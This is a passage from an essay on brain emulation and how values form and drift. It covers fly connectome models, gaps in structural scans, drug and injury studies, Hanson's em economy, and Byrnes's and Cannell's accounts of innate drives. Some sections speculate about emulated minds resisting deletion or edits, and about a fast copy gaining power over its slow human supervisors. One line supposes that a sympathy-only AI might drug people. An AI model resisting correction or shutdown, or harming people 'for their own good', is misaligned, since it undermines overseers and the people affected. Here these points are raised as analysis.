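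When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, also became active. This happened in every run with the real connection strengths but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones, so the details of the wiring matter. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and compared the results with the model's predictions.

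| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types (95%), which is impressive for something so simple, but predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 (87%). The model also missed 4 of the 14 types that moved the proboscis.

One of the mismatches between the fly-brain model and earlier experiments involved a neuron type called Usnea. Activating these neurons makes living flies extend the proboscis, but activating them in the model did nothing. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides. When they disabled, in only those cells, a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, the effect on the flies was like that of silencing the cells. The wiring diagram included the cells and their connections but not the neuropeptides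 they apparently use to signal.

The model also leaves out hunger. A real fly's response to sugar depends on whether it has eaten, while the model's depends on which neurons the experimenter switches on. The model therefore predicts quite well which cells can make a fly start to feed, but not when a fly would want to. In a copy of a person, what the person wants matters more than which cells can trigger an action.

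Success with flies may also be hard to repeat with people. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring drives much of what they do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. In a human brain, more of what matters may therefore lie in synaptic strengths, which synapse counts capture only roughly.

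### Attaching a body and a world

An emulated brain needs something to receive its signals and send signals back. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a simulated or robotic body in an environment, and they note that people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental deficits within days. The body also supplies hormones, nutrients and possibly immune signals. They estimate that human metabolism involves about 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, and expect a model of them to be complicated but small compared with the brain model.

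Some parts of the body can probably be generic. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that one standard spinal cord might serve every emulation, though each might need months to learn to control it. This seems a reasonable simplification, since people with spinal injuries remain the same people. Standard hormone levels are riskier. If someone's unusual calm or sex drive depends partly on her hormones, her copy could have different priorities even if the scan captured every synapse correctly.

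In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected Shiu and colleagues' fruit fly brain model to a virtual body. The company describes the method in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Virtual sugar or dust activates sensory neurons in the model. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The fly also has a simulated visual system, but visual input has little influence on its behavior.

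The company's Michael Andregg made a bolder claim in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), crediting the fly with an often-repeated "91% behavior accuracy". The announcement does not explain how this was measured. The number matches one result from the 2024 experiment, in which 10 of the 11 cell types that the model predicted would move the proboscis did so. Another Eon text, in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, credits the earlier, bodiless model with 95% accuracy, which matches its 101 correct predictions out of 106. If these are the sources, both percentages describe how well a model without a body predicted a single feeding movement. Eon's technical account gives no accuracy score for the embodied fly, so there is no basis for reading 91% as the share of a fly's behaviour that it reproduces.

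Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulation copies a brain. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the link between them with reinforcement learning. The fly walked, even though the connectome came from an animal without legs. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* also quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who thinks a random network might make Eon's fly walk too. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now works at Eon, agreed that the embodied fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

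Andregg also wrote that a successful human upload would keep the person's "values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". That may be true of a good enough copy, but the fly model isn't evidence for it. Eon says the model largely lacks internal states, learning and hormonal changes, and can't form long-term memories.

A newer map removed one of Eon's limitations. The HHMI Janelia research campus released a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. By September 2026 people were posting videos of the "fly" playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not run the full loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned one track, could not play others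 and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers had trained a flexible extra network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself, so almost any behaviour could have come from the training.

The body may also contribute more to behaviour than these set-ups allow. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes another fly map, which *Nature* published in June 2026. The map traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body and suggests that many local circuits share control of behaviour. If human feelings depend on similar loops through the heart and gut, a copy with a crude body could lose part of those feelings even if its brain were perfect.

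After assembling the parts, the builders still have to run them. Zanichelli and colleagues report simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, but with greatly simplified biology. Computer memory and the connections between processors now limit such simulations more than computing speed does. A team short of computer memory would be tempted to leave out slow chemical processes, since a copy can talk and move without many of them. The team would also have to include plasticity, so the copy's values could change as it learned.

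### Stanford's digital brain

In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project that sounds like an alternative to the kind of scan needed to copy a brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the project will collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or 140 hours each. Private donors are paying for it, and the article notes doubts about its usefulness and feasibility.

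*Stanford Digital Brain Project* (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, 2026) describes a project that will combine a type of MRI that shows brain activity to about a millimetre with magnetic recordings that show its timing to about a millisecond, then train an AI model to predict activity across many people and tasks. The project will not map anyone's wiring. Stanford researchers had earlier built a similar model of part of the mouse brain. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes how that model learned from recordings to predict neurons' responses to images.

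Such a model is a simulation rather than an emulation. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of neurons, so the MRI can't separate cells that do different things. The Stanford team hopes that combining both kinds of recording with data on behaviour will let the model infer finer detail than either instrument can record. If that works, it could help the snapshot route by showing how living human brains behave. But a model trained on about 100 people will mostly learn what they have in common. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* uses "digital twin" in a stricter sense, for a model that takes its data from one person and keeps updating as new measurements come in.

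### What a structural scan would miss

The table covers a purely structural scan, meaning electron microscopy of preserved tissue with no molecular labels and no recordings from the living person.

| What may matter for values | Would the scan show it? | Where else it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Yes, apart from damage and tracing errors | |
| Strength and sign of synapses | Partly, from shape and number | Molecular labels, recordings |
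| Types of receptor and ion channel | Very little | Molecular labels |
| Signals that bypass synapses | No | Labels for neuropeptides and their receptors, experiments on living tissue |
| Usual hormone and neuromodulator levels | No | Repeated measurements during life |
| How synapses change with experience | No | Experiments on living tissue |
| How the body reacts to events | No | Body scans and recordings during life |

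On this evidence, a structural scan would preserve what a person has learned about the world better than how strongly she cares about it. Much of what she learns changes which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. The strength of her drives depends more on receptors, chemistry and the body, which such a scan barely captures.

Builders could fill gaps in a scan with typical human figures. This might produce a mind within the human range, but it would make the copy more like the average person than the original was, especially in whatever made the original unusual. Average figures could also conflict with the measured ones. Suppose a neuron has very strong inputs and, to compensate, few of the ion channels that make it excitable. A copy with the real inputs and an average number of channels would fire too much. Many such mismatches could add up to a temperament that no human has.

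Better scans would help with some of this. Zanichelli and colleagues describe expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue until they can see synapses with ordinary light, while labels still mark particular proteins. That could supply many of the missing receptor types, but not the person's usual hormone levels or how her heart and stomach react when she sees a dog being kicked. Somebody would have to measure those while she was alive, ideally over several years, and the measurements would cost little compared with the scan.

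## How a copied mind's values could change once it runs

A good copy starts with its original's values but may not keep them. Like anyone, it will change as it learns, and errors in the simulation could also change it in ways unrelated to its experience. It will also live in circumstances no human has ever faced.

### Learning and drift

A copy without plasticity couldn't form lasting memories. It might follow a conversation for a few minutes, while the activity in its circuits lasted, and then lose track of it. Its values would stay fixed, but it also couldn't permanently correct its mistakes. If somebody showed the frozen copy of a factory owner that his factory was poisoning a river, the copy might be horrified and then forget what it had learned.

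A copied brain with plasticity can change its mind, but it needs the right rules for learning. Suppose the model weakens every synapse by 0.1% a day more than a real brain would, and nothing corrects the error. After a year, the synapses would have lost about 31% of their strength (0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69). Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical net change of about 2% after a year (√365 × 0.1%). Builders should therefore worry more about a small bias in the rules than about noise.

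A general weakening of learning would be obvious, since the copy would keep forgetting things. A bias in one kind of learning could go unnoticed for longer. For example, a copy that learned slightly too much from praise and too little from criticism might slowly become vain even though it kept all its memories.

Research on antidepressants suggests that a small chemical change can affect learning. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, 66 people took either escitalopram or a placebo for at least three weeks. The drug reduced reinforcement sensitivity, which is roughly how strongly past rewards and penalties influence the next choice. The study did not measure values, so we can only guess whether such a change would alter them over several years.

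Builders could save the copy's first state, restart it a year later and compare its answers with those of the copy that had kept running, which nobody can do with a living person. This would show how much the running copy's values had changed. It wouldn't show how much the original person's values would have changed in the same year, and a scan that requires slicing up the brain would leave no living original to compare it with.

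### Drugs that change the price of pain

The psychologist Molly Crockett has led two experiments on whether brain chemistry affects people's willingness to harm others. In 2010 her team gave volunteers citalopram (an antidepressant that strengthens serotonin signalling), a comparison drug or a placebo. The sample was small, with 24 men according to the Save My Exams study guide *Key Study 1 (Agonist): Crockett et al. (2010)*. On citalopram, participants were more likely to judge that killing one person to save several was forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also turned down fewer unfair offers in a game where refusing costs the other player money. Both effects were stronger in people with more empathy.

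Those dilemmas were hypothetical. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used real money and real electric shocks. Each participant made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. Sometimes the participant would receive the shocks, and sometimes an anonymous stranger would. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out. Leaving out a term for loss aversion, the researchers modelled the value of switching to the other option as

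ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is the person's aversion to harm. Someone with a given κ will accept an extra shock for any payment above κ/(1 − κ). If money is in pounds, raising κ from 0.3 to 0.4 raises that price from 43p to 67p, so a fairly small change in the parameter makes a large difference to behaviour.

In the first study, 89 people took a single dose of citalopram or a placebo. The average price of a shock to oneself was 35p on the placebo and 60p on citalopram, and the price of a shock to a stranger was 44p and 73p. In the second study, 86 people took levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, or a placebo. People on the placebo were more reluctant to hurt a stranger than themselves, but levodopa reduced this difference, and those who took it gave the stranger about ten more shocks on average. The levodopa result is weaker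 because it only just reached statistical significance in the fitted model (p = 0.040) and missed it in the raw choices (p = 0.084).

Citalopram increased the amount of money people would give up to prevent shocks, both to themselves and to strangers. On the placebo, they would give up about 1.26 times as much to prevent a stranger's shock as to prevent their own, and on the drug, about 1.22 times as much. Serotonin seems to have changed how bad people considered any pain to be, without much changing how they weighed others against themselves. The review *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* similarly discusses serotonin's role in making people hold back when they expect something unpleasant.

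The 2015 experiment supports the general idea of the 2010 one, but it isn't an independent replication because it came from the same lead researcher and used a different task. *Impressions about harm are formed rapidly and then refined, modulated by serotonin* isn't an independent replication either. In that trial, 74 people took citalopram or a placebo for a week and judged other players' motives. Not all related findings have held up. Zou, Wu and Liu (2025) reanalysed an earlier study that had reported an effect of stress, ran a preregistered replication, and found no effect in either (*No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*).

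A drug can also change what people choose without changing what they think is right. *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* found this effect with the sedative lorazepam, though its two experiments had only 41 and 31 participants. A copy with the wrong chemistry might similarly state the same moral opinions as the original but act differently.

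### Treatments for Parkinson's disease

Drugs can have more dramatic effects in people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys neurons that release dopamine. Some patients who take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (2020), by Binck, Pauly and colleagues, reports such a disorder in 15.4% of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9% of 217 patients not taking them. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* reports a rate of 12.7% in a Spanish group of 613 patients and 1.6% in people without Parkinson's. The risk rose with the dose of agonist.

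Reported rates of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients vary a lot with the method. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* reports that 26.5 to 29.3% of patients in ICARUS, a large study, were affected at any one time. In a Brazilian study, *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* (2026), 42 of 90 patients reported symptoms on a short questionnaire. Doctors also choose who gets dopamine agonists, so some of the difference between patients who take them and those who don't may have existed before treatment.

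A patient whose medication leads him to gamble away his savings may still sincerely believe that his family matters more than gambling. His doctor can lower the dose, but if a copy's simulated dopamine system were permanently too active, somebody would have to notice the problem and know which number in the model to change.

Deep brain stimulation is more like a fault in a few circuits. Surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to a small region deep in the brain, usually to relieve tremor and stiffness. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, 40 patients scored lower on persistence three months after surgery, and their relatives reported that the patients thought less before acting. *Becoming more oneself?* points out that the patients themselves had noticed no change in how much they thought ahead, so a copy with the same fault might honestly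 report that it felt fine.

Later research is more reassuring. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, found little evidence that stimulation changes personality traits, although most of the studies they reviewed were small and only one was a randomised trial. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, asked patients before surgery which three of their characteristics they most feared losing. Among the 49 who completed the study, average ratings of those characteristics rose over the next year, as did their partners' ratings. Six months after surgery, 23 patients reported a sizeable increase in at least one characteristic and 4 reported a sizeable decrease. The study had no comparison group without surgery,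 but the increases were unrelated to how much patients' movement had improved.

Builders could ask a person the same question shortly before the scan. A standard questionnaire may not mention what that person would most hate to lose.

### Dementia and brain injury

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked which kinds of mental damage make someone seem like a different person. They surveyed 248 people, mostly patients' spouses, from online support groups for three diseases: frontotemporal dementia, which can reduce empathy and concern for social rules; Alzheimer's disease, which is better known for destroying memory; and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly paralyses the body. The table shows the average ratings.

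| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person underneath? (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Ever seems like a stranger? (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Effect on daily functioning (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

All three diseases affected daily life about equally, so severity doesn't explain the differences. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed the symptoms together, change in moral traits was the best predictor of whether a patient seemed like a different person (a standardised coefficient of 0.73). Language problems had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect.

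The same relatives rated both the moral changes and the change of identity, years after the symptoms began, so a spouse who felt her husband had become a stranger may also have remembered him as kinder than he was. The survey also measured how patients seemed to others and did not test their values. It is still a warning for the snapshot route. A structural scan captures knowledge better than drives, so a flawed copy might keep the person's memories but have the indifference seen in frontotemporal dementia.

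Brain injuries can change personality too. *Personality change after traumatic brain injury* (Burns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 17 studies and estimated that 29% of patients develop a personality disorder because of the injury and 68% have some broader change in personality. The 68% estimate is uncertain, since it fell to 43% after a correction for missing small studies. The changes usually persisted.

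That is a lot of change, but not all of it is in values. The most commonly reported symptoms were irritability, depression and unstable moods, while only three of the 101 studies in the wider review listed loss of empathy. A father who now shouts at his children may love them as much as before. Few studies have measured values directly. Van Bost, Van Damme and Crombez (2017), in *The role of acceptance and values in quality of life*, gave Schwartz's values questionnaire to 68 people with brain injuries and believed they were the first to do so. They had no scores from before the injuries, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's values had changed.

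Some patients say that their values changed. *A meaningful everyday life experienced by adults with acquired neurological impairments* lists nine studies with such reports, in which patients often describe appreciating life or close relationships more. Nearly dying could have that effect on anyone, with or without brain damage.

### Living without the old body

Severe paralysis shows how much of a person can survive when the body stops working. People with locked-in syndrome are awake and can think, but most can move only their eyes. Nizzi, Demertzi and colleagues asked such patients whether they still felt like the same person (*From armchair to wheelchair*, 2012), and most of the 44 who gave complete answers did. Twenty healthy medical professionals who imagined being locked in expected to feel much less like the same person. However, only 32% of the patients who received the questionnaire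 returned it, and those coping badly may have been less likely to reply.

Ciećwierska, Lulé and colleagues (2023), in *Religiosity in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a cross-country comparison*, came closer to following a value over time. They interviewed 71 Polish and German ALS patients twice, a little over a year apart. The Polish patients lost about 12 points on a 48-point scale of physical function, and the Germans lost about 9. Both groups became more depressed, but their religiosity hardly changed, going from 9.95 to 9.71 in Poland and from 9.67 to 9.45 in Germany. Religiosity is only one part of what people care about, and the researchers excluded patients with dementia, but the study is good evidence that a person can lose a lot of physical function without losing a deeply held commitment.

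An emulation could lose much more than movement, whereas locked-in patients can usually still feel their bodies, and they keep their own hearts and glands. People with spinal cord injuries often lose sensation as well. *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2012) found that 30 such patients felt more detached from their bodies than healthy people did. This detachment is not a change in values, but no patient has shown what would happen if the body's signals vanished or came from a crude substitute.

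Priorities can also shift as people adapt. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* describes "response shift", in which patients re-rank what matters to them after a major life change, and gives locked-in syndrome as a likely example. A copy that stopped caring about food because it no longer ate would be adapting in the same way. Its builders would need to decide in advance which such changes to accept.

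### Speed, isolation and deletion

Eth reports that the economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to run about 1,000 times faster than humans, and perhaps sometimes a million times faster. At 1,000 times human speed, a copy would live through 26 years in nine and a half days. Smallenbroek and colleagues found that ordinary people's values changed noticeably over a period that long. After two months, the copy would have lived longer than any human has, and nobody knows what happens to a person's values beyond that age.

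Speed could also isolate the copy. If a friend took one minute to answer a question, the wait would feel like almost 17 hours to the copy. It would probably come to prefer the company of other fast emulations, and their opinions would then shape it more than those of anyone it knew before the scan. Speed would also give the copy power, because it would have six weeks to plan while a human supervisor spent an hour reading its report. Someone who has been honest for ten years in an ordinary job has never been tested with that much power.

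In Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), most ems (emulations) are temporary copies, made for a short task and then deleted. Hanson doesn't expect them to resist, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. They might not, if each one thinks of deletion as forgetting an afternoon while the rest of him carries on. But a copy of somebody who was terrified of death might see it differently, especially after working long enough to make friends or form its own plans. If owners kept copying only people who didn't mind being deleted, indifference to one's own death would soon become very common among ems.

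### Hanson's labour market

Hanson's main argument is that this kind of selection acts on the whole economy. An emulation, or "em", is software, so it's cheap to copy. Once renting an em costs less than paying a human, employers copy good workers to fill as many jobs as they can. These workers compete, which pushes wages down until they barely cover the cost of running an em. An em that insists on long holidays can't pay for its own computer time. Employers copy the most profitable ems, and they also choose the ems' training and any "tweaks" to their minds to increase profit.

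Selective copying could change the values of a population without altering any individual mind. Suppose that 1% of ems happily work every evening, and that in each round of copying employers make 10% more copies of them than of the others. After 100 rounds, they would make up more than 99% of the population. Each of them could still be within the human range, but together they would be a very narrow sample of it.

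The change in values need not be harmful. Hanson thinks most ems would be more patient, rational and focused on work than people are now, and he sees weaker evidence that they would also be more trustworthy and law-abiding. But NetGalley's *The Age of Em* describes them as rejecting "many of the values we hold dear".

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks Hanson doesn't take the tweaks far enough. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, he expects employers to reduce ems' sex drive almost immediately and to combine this with stimulants. He predicts that workers would eventually think only about the task in front of them and not want to think about anything else. He sees almost no interesting difference between that world and an economy with no people in it.

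I find Alexander's version hard to dismiss if Hanson's premises hold, but they may not.

 

Bryan Caplan, another economist, accepted the technology for the sake of argument but still complained in Econlib (2016) that Hanson's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". Eth points out that the scenario also needs emulation to arrive long before other kinds of human-level AI, since employers would otherwise have cheaper workers. That order now looks unlikely, because AI programs already do a good deal of paid work and nobody has a working emulation of even a worm. If emulations come late, their values may depend less on a labour market and more on whoever pays to make them.

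### Whether a copy could refuse

Eth expects emulations to avoid changing themselves into agents they don't want to become. That seems right, though incomplete. Most people who love their children would refuse a pill that ended that love, even if it also made them happier, and an accurate copy of them would refuse too.

But refusing only helps if the owner of the computer has to respect the refusal. Otherwise, the owner could pause the copy, edit it and start it again. Even an owner who always asked for consent could get around a refusal. If 999 copies out of 1,000 turned down a change, the owner could delete them and make 999 more copies of the one that agreed. The owner could also restart a copy from an earlier state and ask again in a different way, and the copy wouldn't remember saying no.

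To protect itself, a copy would need legal rights, some control over its own files and a way to find out what had happened to its other copies. A copy running on somebody else's machine can't provide these for itself, though laws might.

A copied mind might also accept changes one at a time that it would have rejected all at once. A tired copy might accept a tweak that reduced fatigue, then one that reduced boredom, and then one that stopped it missing its family. It would judge each tweak by the values it had after the previous one. Relatives of patients with brain stimulation sometimes noticed changes that the patients had missed, so a copy would be wise to let someone who knew the original review each change.

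### Choosing whom to copy

The choice of original matters a great deal if a copy may drift and may be unable to protect itself. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, propose choosing the first person roughly as NASA chose its first astronauts. Candidates would be volunteers aged 21 to 65, and a long training period would let the selectors get to know them and give candidates time to withdraw. Members of the research team and their relatives could not apply. In terms of Schwartz's values, the ideal candidate would care about universalism and benevolence, as well as achievement, self-direction and stimulation, which are associated with life satisfaction. They would care less about power and tradition.

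Anyone who badly wanted the position could learn to give the right answers, but years of records and the opinions of former colleagues would be harder to fake. It would also help to look for someone whose concern for others is near the top of their priorities, since Lake and colleagues found that people's most important values are also their most stable. A person who had held real authority and given it up willingly would probably be a better choice than someone who had never been tempted by it.

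Careful selection may not happen. Eth thinks people would generally prefer to upload somebody more ethical than themselves, but admits that unethical people might have the means to get themselves uploaded. Kent (2019) notes in *Replication Ethics* that scanning one brain and copying the resulting software many times would probably take fewer resources than scanning many brains, which is a reason to copy very few people. A million copies of one admirable woman would all share any weakness the selectors had missed, and a tweak or temptation that changed one copy would probably change most of the others. Eth suggests drawing emulations from diverse cultures. That would take more resources, but people who started out different would be less likely to go wrong in the same way and more likely to notice when one of the others went wrong.

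## How inborn drives and experience combine into values

Anyone who grows a mind instead of copying one needs to know how inborn drives and experience together produce adult values, and how far off those values will be if the drives are slightly wrong.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed account. Several other writers agree that values grow out of drives and experience but disagree with him about how much the drives contribute.

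### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, which changes little after birth. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, cerebellum, amygdala and striatum, a deep region involved in learning from reward. He thinks it starts with random connections, so a newborn's cortex contains no information about dogs or fairness. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies its circuits in detail, and they supply the rewards that the learning subsystem learns from.

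The steering subsystem can't use the cortex's concepts directly, so it relies on its own crude senses. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes gives the example of an inborn face detector, which some evidence suggests the human brainstem has. It responds to any three dark blobs in a rough triangle, a pattern that faces happen to fit.

If Byrnes is right, Turing's notebook is a fair picture of the learning subsystem but not of the steering subsystem.

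An essay in Asterisk collects evidence for the division. A 2023 study found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as expected if most of evolution's specific instructions are there. Another team found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, so even a tiny brain seems to have many separate teaching signals. These findings are reasonable support for the division, but the hypothalamus also controls body temperature and hormones, and might need many cell types for that even if it sent the cortex no teaching signals.

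### How an inborn circuit can respond to a learned concept

Suppose a woman gets a text message from a friend who has just failed an exam, and she feels a pang. Her knowledge of English, exams and this friend all came from experience, so her genome can't have specified which neurons would represent them. Yet according to Byrnes, the pang depends on a circuit in her hypothalamus or brainstem. That circuit has to react to "my friend is sad" without containing the concept of a friend. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem.

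Byrnes describes a simple example in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object, nearly always its mother but sometimes a boot, and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests that a crude inborn detector fires at anything roughly mother-like, while a second circuit, which receives much richer visual information, learns to predict when the detector will fire. Those few hours are a critical period, a stage of development when experience has effects it doesn't have later. When the period ends, the second circuit stops learning. The gosling now has a precise detector for its own mother, connected to inborn circuits that can reward it for staying close.

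Byrnes thinks the human brain has many circuits like the second one, and he calls them short-term predictors. A standard learning rule for such a circuit is

w ← w + η(s − p)x

where x is the activity of the learned concepts, w is the strength of their connections to the predictor, p is its prediction (w times x, added up over all the concepts), s is what the steering subsystem actually did, and η is the learning rate. If the concept "spider" is active whenever the brainstem reacts to a spider, its connection grows stronger. Eventually the predictor can set off the reaction by itself, so a person may jump on hearing that there is a spider behind them.

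A friend's sadness is harder, because no sense organ detects it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes roughly these steps:

1. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people switch on a signal that means "thinking of another person". A predictor learns to switch on the same signal when the person is absent but in mind.
2. For a fraction of a second, the signal draws attention away from the woman's own bodily feelings.
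3. The part of her cortex that represents feelings is now free to settle on whatever fits the friend she is thinking about, in this case sadness.
4. A predictor that learned to recognise the woman's own sadness responds. Its learning rate is above zero only while she attends to her own body, so her friend's moods never retrain it.
5. The steering subsystem receives "sadness" and "another person" together, and can react to the combination.

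This isn't yet kindness, because the same steps could produce envy if the inborn reaction to somebody else's happiness were unpleasant. The steps also limit what social instincts can respond to. The steering subsystem has no representation of a saxophone, so it can react to how a friend seems to feel, but not to the friend looking at a saxophone.

### Sympathy and approval

To get from recognising a feeling to caring about it, Byrnes adds two more quantities. One records whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and the other is a brief jump in arousal that reflects how important the encounter feels. A simplified version of the resulting reward is

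R = a × f × p

where a is the arousal, f runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and p runs from −1 if the other person seems miserable to +1 if they seem delighted. With a = 1 and f = 0.8, a friend's unhappiness of −0.5 gives a reward of −0.4, so comforting the friend comes as a relief. If f were −0.8, the same unhappiness would give +0.4, and the sight would be enjoyable. Compassion and spite would therefore come from one circuit with a change of sign.

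*Social drives 1* (2025) sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds.

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes argues that the same circuit also makes approval rewarding. It responds strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments they are nearly always thinking about you. You are therefore most sensitive to people's feelings when those feelings are about you. Byrnes traces much of people's status-seeking and rule-following to the reward of approval.

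He uses the same idea to explain why some people seem to want approval much more than they feel compassion. Someone who reacts weakly to a stranger's voice across the room but strongly to eye contact will mostly get rewards that concern themselves. If that is right, an artificial child with fully human drives might still learn to want praise far more than it wanted anyone to be well, for example if its only human contact was with people speaking directly to it.

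Sympathy also has less desirable effects. Looking away from a suffering friend, or deciding that the friend is unimportant or doing fine, stops the negative reward as effectively as helping does. Sympathy also gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval usually prevents this, so an AI given only sympathy might drug people for their own good.

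Byrnes calls the division into two subsystems "rock-solid in my mind", but describes the compassion and spite circuit as speculative and oversimplified at best. He doesn't know where the neurons that separate friends from enemies are. His account has also kept changing. In June 2026 he added a note to an older post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people to skip it and read the 2025 posts instead. Anyone trying to build these drives into an AI today would have a plausible but incomplete account to work from.

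### Cannell's smaller set of drives

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, expects the inborn part to be simpler. He argues in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) that a learner's surroundings mostly determine what kind of mind it becomes, so a machine that grows up in human culture will think in largely human ways. In his account, the learner starts with curiosity and a drive for empowerment, which roughly means having many options. Formally, empowerment is the largest amount of information an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe later. If every action has a predictable result, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about. A baby who could cause two outcomes and learns to cause sixteen goes from 1 bit of empowerment to 4.

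A child who seeks more control over the world soon finds that its parents control most of it. The child learns that other people's opinions affect what it can do, and tries to influence those opinions just as it earlier tried to control its own limbs. Cannell thinks this is enough to explain the desire for status.

Byrnes replies that infants can't calculate which actions will increase their options, so evolution had to build in many specific drives that usually have that effect. He also points out that people would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired them than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for them. This is a decent argument against the idea that people want admiration only for its usefulness, but it is weaker against Cannell's actual view, because a child who learned early to value important people's opinions might keep doing so out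 of habit.

Cannell doesn't think empowerment is enough for a good mind, because an agent with no other drive would endlessly collect resources and power. He attributes lust, fear, anger and love to older inborn circuits, which attach to learned concepts by what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. An inborn circuit contains a rough version of some concept. As the cortex develops, a cortical circuit with a better version begins to fire at about the same times, and this correlation guides the connection between the two during a critical period. The inborn circuit then benefits from what the cortex goes on to learn. This mechanism is similar to Byrnes's predictors, and Byrnes considers it "very much on the right track".

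In Cannell's plan for an artificial mind, the learner starts out selfish. To get what it wants from other agents, it has to model what they want, so it learns what they value largely as a by-product. The hard part is connecting that knowledge to the learner's own goals before it matures. Cannell suggests finding the relevant circuits in an earlier artificial agent and using them as the inborn proxies for the next one, which evolution could never do.

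Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than they first appear to. Byrnes estimated that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), and Cannell said this sounded reasonable. Byrnes expects about 30 separate social reactions and guesses that Cannell expects about 5. Cannell thinks that most of the complexity in attaching drives to concepts comes from sexual attraction and the instincts that support altruism. So although Cannell gives culture the larger role, he doesn't expect culture alone to make a machine kind.

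### Shard theory and value accretion

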